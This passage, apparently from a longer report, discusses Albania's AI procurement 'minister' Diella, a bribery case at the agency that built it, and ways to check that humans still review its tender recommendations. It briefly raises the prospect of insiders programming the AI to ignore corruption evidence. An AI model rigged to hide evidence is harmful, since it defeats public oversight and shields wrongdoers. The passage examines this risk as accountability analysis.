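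The other case concerns the National Agency for the Information Society, which developed Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of taking bribes and rigging tenders for a criminal group. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, but as of August 2026 nobody had been indicted. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

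People can bribe those who build an AI minister, maintain it and supply its data, even if Rama is right that nobody can bribe software with coffee. *The New York Times*, in a report republished by Alfapress, asked whether somebody could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption. If Diella replaced the judgement of hundreds of purchasing officials, a criminal group might need to corrupt only a few people in one agency, each of whom would be worth a much larger bribe.

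Rama was still promoting the project in September 2026, when he told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). The government could support the claim about accountability by publishing Diella's recommendations next to the commission's decisions. Occasional departures from the recommendations, with good reasons given, would show that people were still deciding. If the commission agreed every time, outsiders would have to check some of the tenders themselves to learn whether Diella's recommendations were very good or the commission had stopped reviewing them.
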